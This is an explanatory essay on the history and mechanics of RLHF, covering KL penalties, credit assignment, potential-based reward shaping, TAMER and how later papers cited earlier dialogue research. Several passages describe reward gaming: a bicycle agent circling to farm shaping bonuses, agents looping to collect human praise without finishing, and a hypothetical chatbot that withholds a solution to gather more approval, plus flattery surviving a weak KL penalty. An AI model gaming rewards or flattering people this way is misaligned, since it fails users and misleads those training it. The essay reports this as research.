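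A moderate penalty also does little against flattery if the pretrained model already flatters people fairly often. In the earlier example of a model that endorses wine at bedtime, each endorsement at the end of tuning received a penalty of only 0.26 points, about half of what it gained from the reward.

The penalty should matter less when the reward is an exact check, such as a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The check is just as reliable for unusual proofs, so penalizing them may only make valid ones slower to find. A developer might still want the penalty to keep the proofs readable, or to stop the model from trying the same approach to every problem.

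## Which turn or word earned the reward

The KL penalty limits how much training can change a model, but training that credits the wrong turn or word can still change it for the worse. Temporal credit assignment is the problem of working out which earlier actions deserve credit for a later reward.

The Cambridge restaurant guide's usual reward is 20 for success minus the number of turns, so a successful eight-turn call scores 12 and a failed one scores −8. Suppose the system checked in the third turn of the successful call whether the caller had said "Chinese", but didn't check in the failed call. The check may account for the whole 20-point difference, but so may a better telephone line in the successful call or a clearer offer in its sixth turn. The penalty per turn doesn't show which turn made the difference, because it is the same for every turn.

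Working out which turn or word earned the reward is a separate problem from reward design, which means deciding what the score should be, for instance whether a call counts as a success if the caller never got the postcode. It is also separate from exploration, since a system that has never tried checking can't learn how much checking helps. The three are easy to confuse in practice because a system that never learns to check may have a reward that doesn't penalize mistakes, may never have tried checking, or may have tried it and credited the result to something else.

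### Passing the reward back

NJFun and ELVIS used value iteration, which passes the final reward back from each state to the states that led to it. This method can separate one turn's effect on the reward from another's because the system takes different actions in the same state on different calls.

Walker pointed out that this method gives two actions equal values if they lead to the same state and neither earns a reward of its own. Suppose ELVIS gives some callers a long summary and others a short one, and afterwards its state records only that it has given a summary. If the long summary irritates callers and they give the call a low rating, that rating reduces the value of the state that both summaries lead to, so it counts equally against the short one.

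One remedy is to record the choice in the state. ELVIS's state included who was leading the conversation, so the two styles had separate states until the end of the call. But every item added to the state leaves fewer calls per state to learn from. Walker settled on 18 states, which still allowed 1,062,882 policies.

### Rewards along the way

The other remedy is reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards for individual actions to the main reward. It can easily change what the system learns to do. In lecture slides, Klassen (2016) gives the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point for every step and gains 100 for reaching a goal. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for each step in the right direction. The bicycle now gains 2 points for each step towards the goal and loses only 1 for each step away, so it can collect points for ever by going round in circles. Jette Randløv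 and Preben Alstrøm had this problem in 1998, when their bicycle circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found which bonuses are safe. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and the bonus for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

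With $\gamma = 1$, a step that gains 3 points in one direction loses 3 in the other, and a full circle gains nothing. Over a whole call, the intermediate terms cancel:

$$\big[\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big] + \big[\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)\big] + \dots + \big[\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_{T-1})\big] = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Suppose the restaurant guide's potential is 0 at the start, 6 once it knows the type of food, 12 once it has offered a suitable restaurant, and 0 again when the call ends. The turn that establishes the type of food and the turn that offers the restaurant each earn 6 extra points, and the last turn loses 12. An eight-turn success still scores 12 in total, but the two useful turns are now rewarded as they happen.

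The general proof shows that shaping changes the value of each action from $Q(s,a)$ to $Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$. Every action in a state loses the same amount, so the best action stays the same. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added bonus may change the best policy, unless the designer can assume more about the task.

The ideal potential is the true value of each state, because each turn's shaped reward would then immediately show whether the turn had improved or damaged the system's prospects. Nobody knows these values before training, so the designer has to guess. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with such bonuses makes the same updates as a learner without them whose value estimates start at $\Phi$. The bonuses can therefore speed up learning, but a bad guess slows it down.

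For dialogue, the guess can come from data. Su, Vandyke and colleagues (2015), in *Reward Shaping with Recurrent Neural Networks for Speeding up On-Line Policy Learning*, trained a network on 18,000 simulated calls. It gave each turn $t$ a number $r_t$, and training pushed these numbers to add up to the call's return $R$ by minimising

$$\Big(R - \sum_{t} r_t\Big)^2$$

There are endless ways to divide 12 points among eight turns. But the network has to apply one rule to all the calls, so it gives larger shares to the kinds of turn that distinguish good calls from bad ones. Su and colleagues then used each turn's number as the potential. (El Asri and colleagues' enriched reward had no such safeguard, so it could change the best policy.)

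In simulation, policies with the learned bonuses improved faster over their first 1,000 calls than policies with no bonuses or with hand-written ones, which required knowing what the user wanted. Su and colleagues then trained policies from scratch on 400 calls from paid users, three with the learned bonuses and three without. The learned bonuses again sped up early training, as expected, but three policies per method is a small sample. The bonuses may wrongly credit a turn that merely tends to occur in good calls, but the potential form should keep such errors from changing the best policy.

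The researchers admitted that they could have trained the policy directly on the simulator. They hoped the network would also work on other subjects, but had not tested this. One version of the network predicted returns about as well when trained on 1,000 calls as on 18,000, and 1,000 is few enough for people to label by hand.

### Trainers who look ahead

A live trainer can do much of the credit assignment. Someone watching *Tetris* can see that a piece has left an awkward gap and object immediately, long before the gap does any damage. Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, assumed that trainers consider an action's later effects when they judge it. Their agent therefore treats feedback as a label for its recent behaviour. It learns a function $\hat H(s,a)$ that predicts the trainer's feedback, then takes the action with the highest predicted feedback. It does not add up the feedback it might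 get later, which amounts to setting the discount factor $\gamma$ to 0.

That leaves the few moments between an action and the trainer's reaction to it. The first version of TAMER credited feedback to a single move, much as Cobot credited it mainly to its latest unprompted action. This works in *Tetris*, where the agent placed less than one piece a second. Faster tasks need something better, and Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, divided each piece of feedback among recent actions. An action that began $t_i$ seconds before the feedback and ended $t_{i-1}$ seconds before it gets the share

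$$c_i = \int_{t_{i-1}}^{t_i} f(x)\,dx$$

where $f$ describes how long people take to react. In one task, which had an action every 0.15 seconds, the researchers assumed that any delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was equally likely. If the trainer presses a key just as an action ends, that action gets no credit, because nobody reacts so quickly. The one before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each.

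Human foresight let TAMER's agents learn very quickly but limited how well they could play. Nine people trained *Tetris* agents after two practice runs. By the third game, their agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines. The best comparable method that learned without a trainer had cleared about 5 lines by then and peaked at 50 after 120 games. Other methods eventually did far better, including one that had learned nothing by its 500th game but was clearing 586,103 lines a game after 3,000. TAMER's agents never improved much on their third game, and most trainers had stopped by the fifth, saying they couldn't teach the agent to play any better.

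### Collecting praise without finishing

Reinforcement learning agents normally count future rewards, and in 2012 Knox and Stone tested what happens when those rewards come from human feedback. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, they first examined 46 people who had already trained TAMER agents. Forty-five had given more praise than criticism, including eight whose *Tetris* agents couldn't clear ten lines a game.

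An agent that values future praise may then do better by never finishing. Suppose it can walk in a loop and earn an average of 0.5 points a step. With $\gamma = 1$, the loop is worth an infinite amount. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it is worth $0.5/(1-0.99) = 50$ points, possibly more than the trainer ever gives for reaching the goal. With $\gamma = 0.7$, it is worth only 1.7. Knox and Stone called this the positive circuits problem. It resembles the bicycle's problem, because trainers who praise each step in the right direction rarely subtract those points when the agent returns to where it was.

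They tested this with feedback models from 19 people who had taught a simulated car to drive out of a valley. With $\gamma = 1$, all 19 resulting policies got the worst possible score, although each collected more predicted praise than the policy from the same model with $\gamma = 0$. But these people had trained agents that ignored the future, and might have given different feedback to agents that didn't. The researchers therefore had 42 online workers teach an agent to cross a small grid, with one of five discount factors applied during training. Agents reached the goal less reliably as the discount factor rose, and the difference between 0 and 1 was significant (p = 0.0006). Of the 42 resulting feedback models, 35 contained at least one loop with positive total feedback.

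Earlier researchers had chosen low discount factors, apparently without noticing the pattern. Cobot's was 0.7, so praise five actions ahead counted for 17% of its full value.

If an agent ignores future reward, its trainer can teach it what to do but not what the task is for. When something blocks the usual path, that agent needs new lessons, whereas an agent that knew the goal could look for another way. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) reported the first agents to learn successfully from a person's feedback while taking future reward into account. It treated the task as continuing after the goal, with the agent moved back to the start and still collecting rewards, so finishing no longer ended the praise. This worked in simple tasks. When the agent updated its estimates mainly for nearby states, as it would probably have to in a large task, the trainers'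 preference for praise caused problems again.

The same incentive could arise in a chatbot trained to maximize a user's total approval over a long conversation. Solving the user's problem in the first reply would end the conversation, so the chatbot would miss any later thumbs-ups.

### One score for a whole answer

Each of these methods worked best when credit had to be divided among few decisions, so designers of dialogue systems in this period kept the number of states small. The Cambridge policies chose among 20 summary actions, and Su and colleagues limited calls to 30 turns, though successful calls averaged fewer than ten. The main reward remained a judgement of the whole call because this was far easier to obtain from callers and logs than a judgement of each turn.

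Standard RLHF goes further and treats a complete answer as a single action. But the model still writes the answer token by token, and training has to adjust the probability of each token. In the simplest version, the change to the model's parameters $\theta$ is proportional to

$$(R - b)\sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $R$ is the answer's score, $b$ is the average score of several answers to the same question, and $y_{<t}$ is the text before token $y_t$. The factor $R - b$ is the same for every token. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, assigns credit in this way. PPO also trains a second network to estimate a value at each token, rather as Bahdanau and colleagues' translation system did. According to Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, researchers still debate how good these estimates are.

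Suppose the long answer about sleep contains one false claim but scores a point above average. Training makes the false claim more probable along with the good advice. This error tends to correct itself over many answers. If otherwise similar answers score half a point lower when they contain the claim, training will eventually make the claim less probable. Giving the whole answer one score is therefore right on average but noisy, and the noise grows with length. If the reward model doesn't lower the score for the false claim, no method of dividing the credit will help, because the reward itself is wrong.

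Early RLHF could tolerate the noise because a typical answer had about 500 tokens. Zhang reports that one model's solutions to competition mathematics problems averaged about 23,000 tokens. In one test of software agents, a run averaged 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If such a run fails because of a wrong command in the third turn, dozens of sensible later turns receive the same penalty.

### Credit for turns and tokens

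Researchers have responded with many finer methods. Zhang's survey found 56 published between January 2024 and July 2026. *VETTA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared several on tasks that take a model many turns. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks. GiGPO and Turn-PPO date from 2025.

| Method | What gets its own credit | Sokoban, sparse rewards | Sokoban, frequent rewards | ScienceWorld |
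|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | The whole run | 28.7 | 60.9 | 38.1 |
| GiGPO | The run, plus actions compared in repeated states | 63.8 | 47.7 | 40.2 |
| PPO, linked across turns | Each token | 35.4 | 29.2 | 40.6 |
| Turn-PPO | Each turn | 78.1 | 78.7 | 50.7 |
| VETTA | Each turn, adjusted for each token | 84.9 | 80.7 | 52.2 |

Credit for each turn did well whether rewards were sparse or frequent. Credit for each token, though finer, did only slightly better than whole-run credit when rewards were sparse, and much worse when they were frequent. A turn may be the natural unit because the environment responds only when the turn is complete. *TRACE* (2026) divides runs at tool calls for a similar reason. Frequent rewards more than doubled GRPO's success but made almost no difference to Turn-PPO, which suggests that intermediate rewards and good credit assignment can partly replace each other.

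The small differences in the table deserve little weight. Chen and colleagues tested each trained model three times on Sokoban and only once on ScienceWorld. Repeating the tests does not measure how much the results would change if they retrained the model.

VETTA first estimates a turn's advantage over the model's usual behaviour. It then raises or lowers the credit of individual tokens so that the adjustments sum to zero over the turn. Suppose a turn has an advantage of 0.5 and its three tokens have advantages of 0.2, −0.1 and −0.4. Subtracting their average, −0.1, gives adjustments of 0.3, 0 and −0.3, so the tokens receive 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. Without this centring, both estimates would affect the credit for the whole turn. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, a small model completed 72.8% of tasks with centring and 55.0% when the researchers simply added the two estimates.

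### Better runs without better steps

Rewarding whole runs can make an agent more successful without improving most of its individual decisions. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) put a model trained with GRPO and its untrained original in identical situations, drew 16 actions from each, and compared their average quality. They measured quality exactly in FrozenLake, a grid-crossing game, and with automatic tests in a programming task. The trained model's actions were better on average in only 42.8% of situations in the game and 46.8% in the programming task. During training on the programming task, the average reward for a whole run rose by 0.331 while the average quality of a step fell by 0.097.

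The trained model recovered from mistakes better than the original model did. When the researchers inserted a wrong action, the trained model's next move was better in about two-thirds of cases. After these mistakes, it finished 51.3% of games, compared with 38.6% for the original. When only a few turns were allowed, its overall advantage shrank, and on some tasks it disappeared or reversed.

The way credit is shared out helps explain this. If only the final result counts, a run that blunders and recovers earns as much as one that goes smoothly, and training reinforces the blunder along with the recovery. The old Cambridge reward distinguished them, because a success in six turns scored 14 and a success in ten scored 10. Zhu and colleagues got a similar effect by varying the number of turns allowed during training, which improved results across different limits and reduced the decline in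 step quality. Exact values for each step also helped in FrozenLake, as did GiGPO. In a test of tool use, where nobody could calculate exact values, GiGPO and PPO did about as well as GRPO.

### When the log cannot settle it

More data does not always solve the problem. Zhang proves that a text record may not be enough to tell even whether an action helped or did harm. Suppose a company trains a chatbot on transcripts of its telephone staff. Half the callers have complicated problems, which the staff can hear in their voices but nothing in the words reveals. The staff ask only these callers an extra question, and every call succeeds.

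Perhaps the callers with complicated problems would have failed without the question, and it would not have harmed the others. Asking everyone would then raise the success rate by 50 percentage points compared with asking no one. Or perhaps those callers would have succeeded anyway, and the question would have driven the others away. Asking everyone would then lower the success rate by 50 points. The transcripts are the same in both cases, so no method that uses only the transcripts can tell which is true.

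Choosing actions at random, as NJFun did during training, avoids this problem because hidden differences between callers can't systematically favour one action. Another solution is to return to the same point and try both actions, which is easy in a puzzle like Sokoban and possible with a simulated user, as in *CollabLLM*. It isn't possible with a real user, who will remember the first reply when the second one arrives.

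## Who cited whom, and which ideas were found again

Scholarly credit is recognition, chiefly by citation, of who introduced an idea. It shares little with temporal credit assignment except the name.

The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1961 that several people usually make the same discovery independently, and that a discovery made by only one person is the exception that needs explaining. He noted that others had proposed this theory before him. He called a discovery made independently by several people a multiple. Examples include calculus, which Newton and Leibniz both invented, and natural selection, which Darwin and Wallace both arrived at.

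In at least two clear cases, separate groups developed similar ways of training on human judgements at about the same time. Kaufmann and colleagues credit two groups, Akrour's and Cheng's, with independently introducing preference-based reinforcement learning. Both presented it at the same European conference in 2011. In 2019 Florian Böhm and colleagues fitted a reward model to people's ratings of news summaries and trained a summariser on its scores. Ziegler and colleagues were doing much the same with comparisons, and described Böhm's work as concurrent.

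### What a reference list can show

A citation shows that the authors knew of a work, but they may not have used it or described it correctly. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), which applied RLHF to summaries of Reddit posts, lists Bahdanau's translation paper among works that used human feedback as a reward. That paper's reward was actually the automatic score BLEU. Ouyang and colleagues made the same mistake in 2022, in a sentence that lists the same six subjects in the same order, from dialogue to evidence extraction. Four people worked on both papers, so they probably reused the sentence.

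A missing citation shows even less, because the writers may not have known the work, or they may have thought it irrelevant, run out of space or cited a later paper instead. Merton also described "obliteration by incorporation", in which an idea becomes so familiar that people stop naming its source.

*Sequence Tutor*, by Jaques and colleagues, seems to be gradually losing credit for the KL penalty. Ziegler and colleagues credited both it and the 2019 chatbot paper that followed. Stiennon and colleagues credited only the chatbot paper. Ouyang and colleagues used the penalty for InstructGPT and did not cite *Sequence Tutor*.

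### Eight earlier works and four later papers

The table shows which earlier works are cited in four papers that extended RLHF from video games to InstructGPT. The row for preference-based reinforcement learning counts any paper from that field published before 2017.

| Earlier work | Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 |
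|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARADISE | No | No | No | No |
| NJFun | No | No | No | No |
| Cobot | No | No | No | No |
| TAMER | Yes | No | No | No |
| Preference-based reinforcement learning | Yes | No | No | No |
| Sugiyama and colleagues, 2012 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Su and colleagues, 2016 | No | No | No | No |
| *Sequence Tutor* | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Stiennon and colleagues cited *Sequence Tutor* only as an example of training on automatic rewards. Christiano and colleagues cited a 2012 article by Cheng's group, but not Cheng's shorter 2011 paper.

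Dialogue researchers were reading about preferences before the Christiano paper appeared. In 2016 Su and colleagues cited PARADISE, as well as work by Sugiyama and by Cheng, and explained why they were not using comparisons. Anyone who found their paper would have found much of the earlier literature through its citations.

### How the later papers acknowledged their debts

Christiano and colleagues credited earlier work fairly generously. They wrote that their algorithm followed the same basic approach as Akrour's, and that their way of asking for feedback "closely follows" a 2012 paper by Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli had already proposed comparing short stretches of behaviour instead of whole demonstrations. But they assumed that the reward measured the distance from an unknown target policy, and they used a program instead of people to judge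 the comparisons.

The other two entries in their column are weaker evidence of influence. They mentioned TAMER mainly to contrast it with their own work, because it also learned a reward function but in "much simpler settings". They cited Sugiyama once, in a list of ten works on learning from ratings or rankings.

Ziegler and colleagues mentioned a "long history" of learning such models from people, but cited nothing from before 2017 for it. They did cite one older dialogue paper, a 2016 study by Jiwei Li and colleagues, for its finding that collecting feedback in batches worked about as well as collecting it continuously.

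Stiennon and colleagues credited their approach to reward modelling to earlier work on "learning to rank", the branch of search engine research on learning which results to put first. This work came from outside the four communities in this history. Their references for it run from 1989 to 2011 and include Thorsten Joachims's work on clicks. If someone skips the first result and clicks the second, the search engine can treat this as a preference for the second. The credit is reasonable, since a ranking model also learns scores from comparisons, but a search engine only has to order existing pages, not train a policy to write new ones that score well.

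In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues gave RLHF a later origin, writing that it was "originally developed for training simple robots in simulated environments and Atari games" and citing work from 2017 and 2018.

### Links through people

A chain of colleagues and citations connects PARADISE to RLHF. Marilyn Walker and Diane Litman worked on both PARADISE and NJFun. Around 2000, their colleagues Satinder Singh and Michael Kearns of AT&T worked on both NJFun and Cobot. Peter Stone also worked on Cobot, and later introduced TAMER with Bradley Knox. Christiano and colleagues cited TAMER in their work on RLHF.

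The chain of ideas is less complete. Stone had seen people reward Cobot, an agent in LambdaMOO, and TAMER also relies on live human reward. But PARADISE's main contribution was a formula that could stand in for users' ratings, and Cobot had no such formula and learned directly from each reward. TAMER did fit a model to feedback, but there is no sign that the idea came from PARADISE.

Olivier Pietquin is a more direct link between the two fields. He had built one of the best early simulated callers, and Christiano and colleagues thanked him first among the people who read drafts of their paper. They also cited a 2016 paper on learning rewards from scored behaviour, which he wrote with Layla El Asri, Romain Laroche and two others. At least one early reader therefore knew the dialogue literature well, which makes it harder to argue that the fields had no contact. The acknowledgement doesn't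 record what he suggested.

Natasha Jaques connects affective computing with the KL penalty. She was a doctoral student in Picard's group at the MIT Media Lab, and *Sequence Tutor* lists her at both MIT and Google Brain. Her co-authors on the 2019 chatbot paper included Picard and Shixiang Gu, who had also worked on *Sequence Tutor*. Ziegler, Stiennon and Ouyang all cited the chatbot paper, which is about learning from text, so Picard's name is in the reference list for InstructGPT, but none of the three cited Picard's earlier work on emotion.

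Within RLHF itself, the most important link is Paul Christiano, the only person who worked on all four of the later papers.

### Lessons learned twice

At first, Ziegler and colleagues asked labellers to score text from 1 to 10. Good labellers often used the scale differently from one another, so the researchers had to adjust the scores. If many scores bunched around a few values, such as 7 and 8, a careless labeller could pass the quality checks with a simple strategy. Scores also drifted during training, as labellers got used to the output of a changing policy.

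Earlier researchers had reported most of this. Sugiyama and colleagues knew that some raters are harsher than others, Yannakakis and Martínez knew that a person's ratings can shift during a session, and MacGlashan and colleagues knew that people judge an action by what the learner did before. Ziegler and colleagues cited none of them and described these problems as ones they had run into themselves, so they seem to have rediscovered the ideas. But they may have known about some of the earlier work, because the 2017 paper had cited both Sugiyama and MacGlashan, and three of its authors also worked with Ziegler.

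The unreliability of paid judgements is a clearer example. The Cambridge group found in 2011 that its callers often reported success when a task was incomplete. Ziegler and colleagues found that their labellers preferred copied sentences even to summaries written by people, and concluded that data quality was probably what limited their results. They agreed with the labellers on the best of four Reddit summaries less than half the time, compared with a quarter of the time if the choices had been random.

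The Cambridge group could filter out bad ratings by checking them against the dialogue log. Summaries have no such log, so Stiennon and colleagues trained and monitored the labellers instead. They gave them detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and regularly told them how they were doing. The labellers then agreed with the researchers on 77% of choices between two summaries, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73%).

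### Three histories of RLHF

Kaufmann and colleagues describe learning from human feedback as a continuous, long-established part of reinforcement learning whose "methods and terminology have evolved over time". In their account, early systems such as Cobot and TAMER learned from numerical rewards, preference-based reinforcement learning replaced the numbers with comparisons, and RLHF broadened the range of feedback again. The 2017 paper supports this account because its authors named the work they had followed. But apart from *Sequence Tutor*, the three papers on language models cite none of the eight earlier works, which therefore influenced them largely through the 2017 paper and its authors.

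Other people see RLHF as a new method that large pretrained models made possible. Ziegler and colleagues wrote that researchers had only recently applied reward learning to modern deep learning, and then only in fairly simple simulated environments. They described their contribution as combining preference learning with advances in pretraining. A good argument for this view is that 5,000 comparisons were enough to change a model's style, probably because the model had already learned from ordinary text to tell happy passages from sad ones. A reward model could not have learned that much about language from 5,000 comparisons alone.

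But Su and colleagues had already used the same approach on a small scale. Their network first learned to compress calls from thousands of unrated examples, and about 150 ratings were then enough to train a policy. Model size also doesn't explain everything that followed. In the Reddit experiments, people preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on feedback to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model about ten times larger that had learned only from examples, the figure was 43%. Stiennon and colleagues used larger models than Ziegler's, but they also improved the labelling, so the progress between the two papers cannot all be due to scale.

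Lambert and colleagues focus more on the assumptions behind RLHF than on who invented it. Their history starts with the advice in the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662 to weigh good and bad outcomes by their probability, and continues through Bentham's attempt to measure pleasure, the economics of utility and the mathematics of control. They argue that "vestigial assumptions" from these fields can become blind spots in RLHF, and they separate the premises researchers stated from those implied by their practice. One implied premise is that a reward remains a sound target even though people's preferences change. Another is that a single model can represent many users by pooling their judgements.

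*Sequence Tutor* did take the KL penalty from control theory, which supports part of this argument. But researchers had already questioned both premises. Cobot's designers had seen their users' tastes change and had tried to keep enthusiasts from outvoting everyone else. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that no system could match everyone's preferences at once, but to save money they had only one person label most comparisons. Developers knew the problem with pooling preferences and accepted it, so "blind spot" is the wrong term for it. The term fits changing preferences better, because a standard reward model cannot represent them.

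Of the three accounts, this one best explains why the older research still matters, because only it explains why researchers had to learn again that the scores people give drift over time. The lineage shows where the algorithm came from, and pretraining helps explain why it worked so well on language.

### Where the story starts

Histories of RLHF start at different points. Kaufmann and colleagues trace human rewards to Cobot in 2001 and the modern form of the method to 2011. Lambert's 2025 textbook opens with TAMER. *B-Pref* (2021), a set of tests, keeps the field's older name, "preference-based reinforcement learning", but credits Christiano and colleagues with the framework for using preferences in deep reinforcement learning.

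Accounts written for people who work with language models start later. In *The Story of RLHF*, Wolfe reports that most researchers credit Stiennon and Ouyang with first applying RLHF to large language models, and names Ziegler and Böhm as the sources Stiennon and Ouyang drew on. Ziegler and colleagues had already tuned a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, so whether that credit is right depends on what counts as large. *InstructionCP* (2024) credits Ouyang and colleagues with having "formally outlined the RLHF algorithm", although they wrote that their methodology followed Ziegler's and Stiennon's.

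Merton described a related pattern, the Matthew effect, in which famous scientists get more credit than unknown ones for similar work. Something similar may happen with papers. The InstructGPT paper is the closest publication to ChatGPT, so newcomers read it first and may credit it with ideas from the earlier work it cites.

Definitions also affect these histories. Kaufmann and colleagues limit their survey mainly to work since 2017 in which people's feedback is the only source of the objective and the system learns from it interactively. This excludes PARADISE, which collected all its ratings before training began. These limits are reasonable for a survey, but readers may assume that the subject itself began in 2017.

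### Why so little crossed over

Attendance at different conferences is a possible but fairly weak explanation for the missing citations. The teams behind NJFun and Cobot both presented work at NIPS, the machine learning conference where the Christiano paper appeared in 2017, and so did Shelton. The Sugiyama paper that Christiano and colleagues did cite came from Interspeech, a speech conference. The long interval may have mattered more, since few people in 2017 would have been reading conference papers from 1999 or 2001.

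Differences in vocabulary explain some of the gaps. Kaufmann and colleagues trace the term RLHF to 2021 and 2022, so nobody searching for it would find the older work. In 2016 Christiano had proposed another name, "semi-supervised reinforcement learning", for systems that get feedback on only some of their experience. That name fits the Cambridge telephone system well, but Su and colleagues called their method "active reward learning". PARADISE was even harder to recognise, because the paper presented it as a way to evaluate dialogue systems and called its output "performance". Vocabulary can't explain why Christiano and colleagues missed Su's paper, though, because they cited a robotics paper called *Active Reward Learning*, and Su's title contains the same three words.

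Systems such as NJFun and Su and colleagues' restaurant guide chose from only a few actions, which explains why their algorithms disappeared. Methods that estimate a value for each action in each state are useless when the action is a whole paragraph. Christiano and colleagues similarly cited the complexity of their tasks as the reason for replacing most of Akrour's components. But people's ratings don't become more reliable when a system has more actions to choose from, so this can't explain why findings about the people giving the ratings were lost as well.

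The evidence is strongest for the shift to neural text generation. Of the nearly 50 works that Ziegler and colleagues cited, only two date from before 2015. The oldest reference in the InstructGPT paper is from 2013. Researchers were still interested in dialogue. Ziegler, Stiennon and Ouyang all cited the same three papers on it, but those papers were all from 2019 and concerned neural networks that write their own replies. People building such networks probably saw a telephone system with prepared prompts as a different kind of machine.

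Even so, these researchers sometimes cited much older work. Stiennon and colleagues cited the 1932 article that introduced the Likert scale for survey answers. They also cited a 1977 report on speech understanding, but for a method of searching through possible sentences rather than for anything about the speakers.
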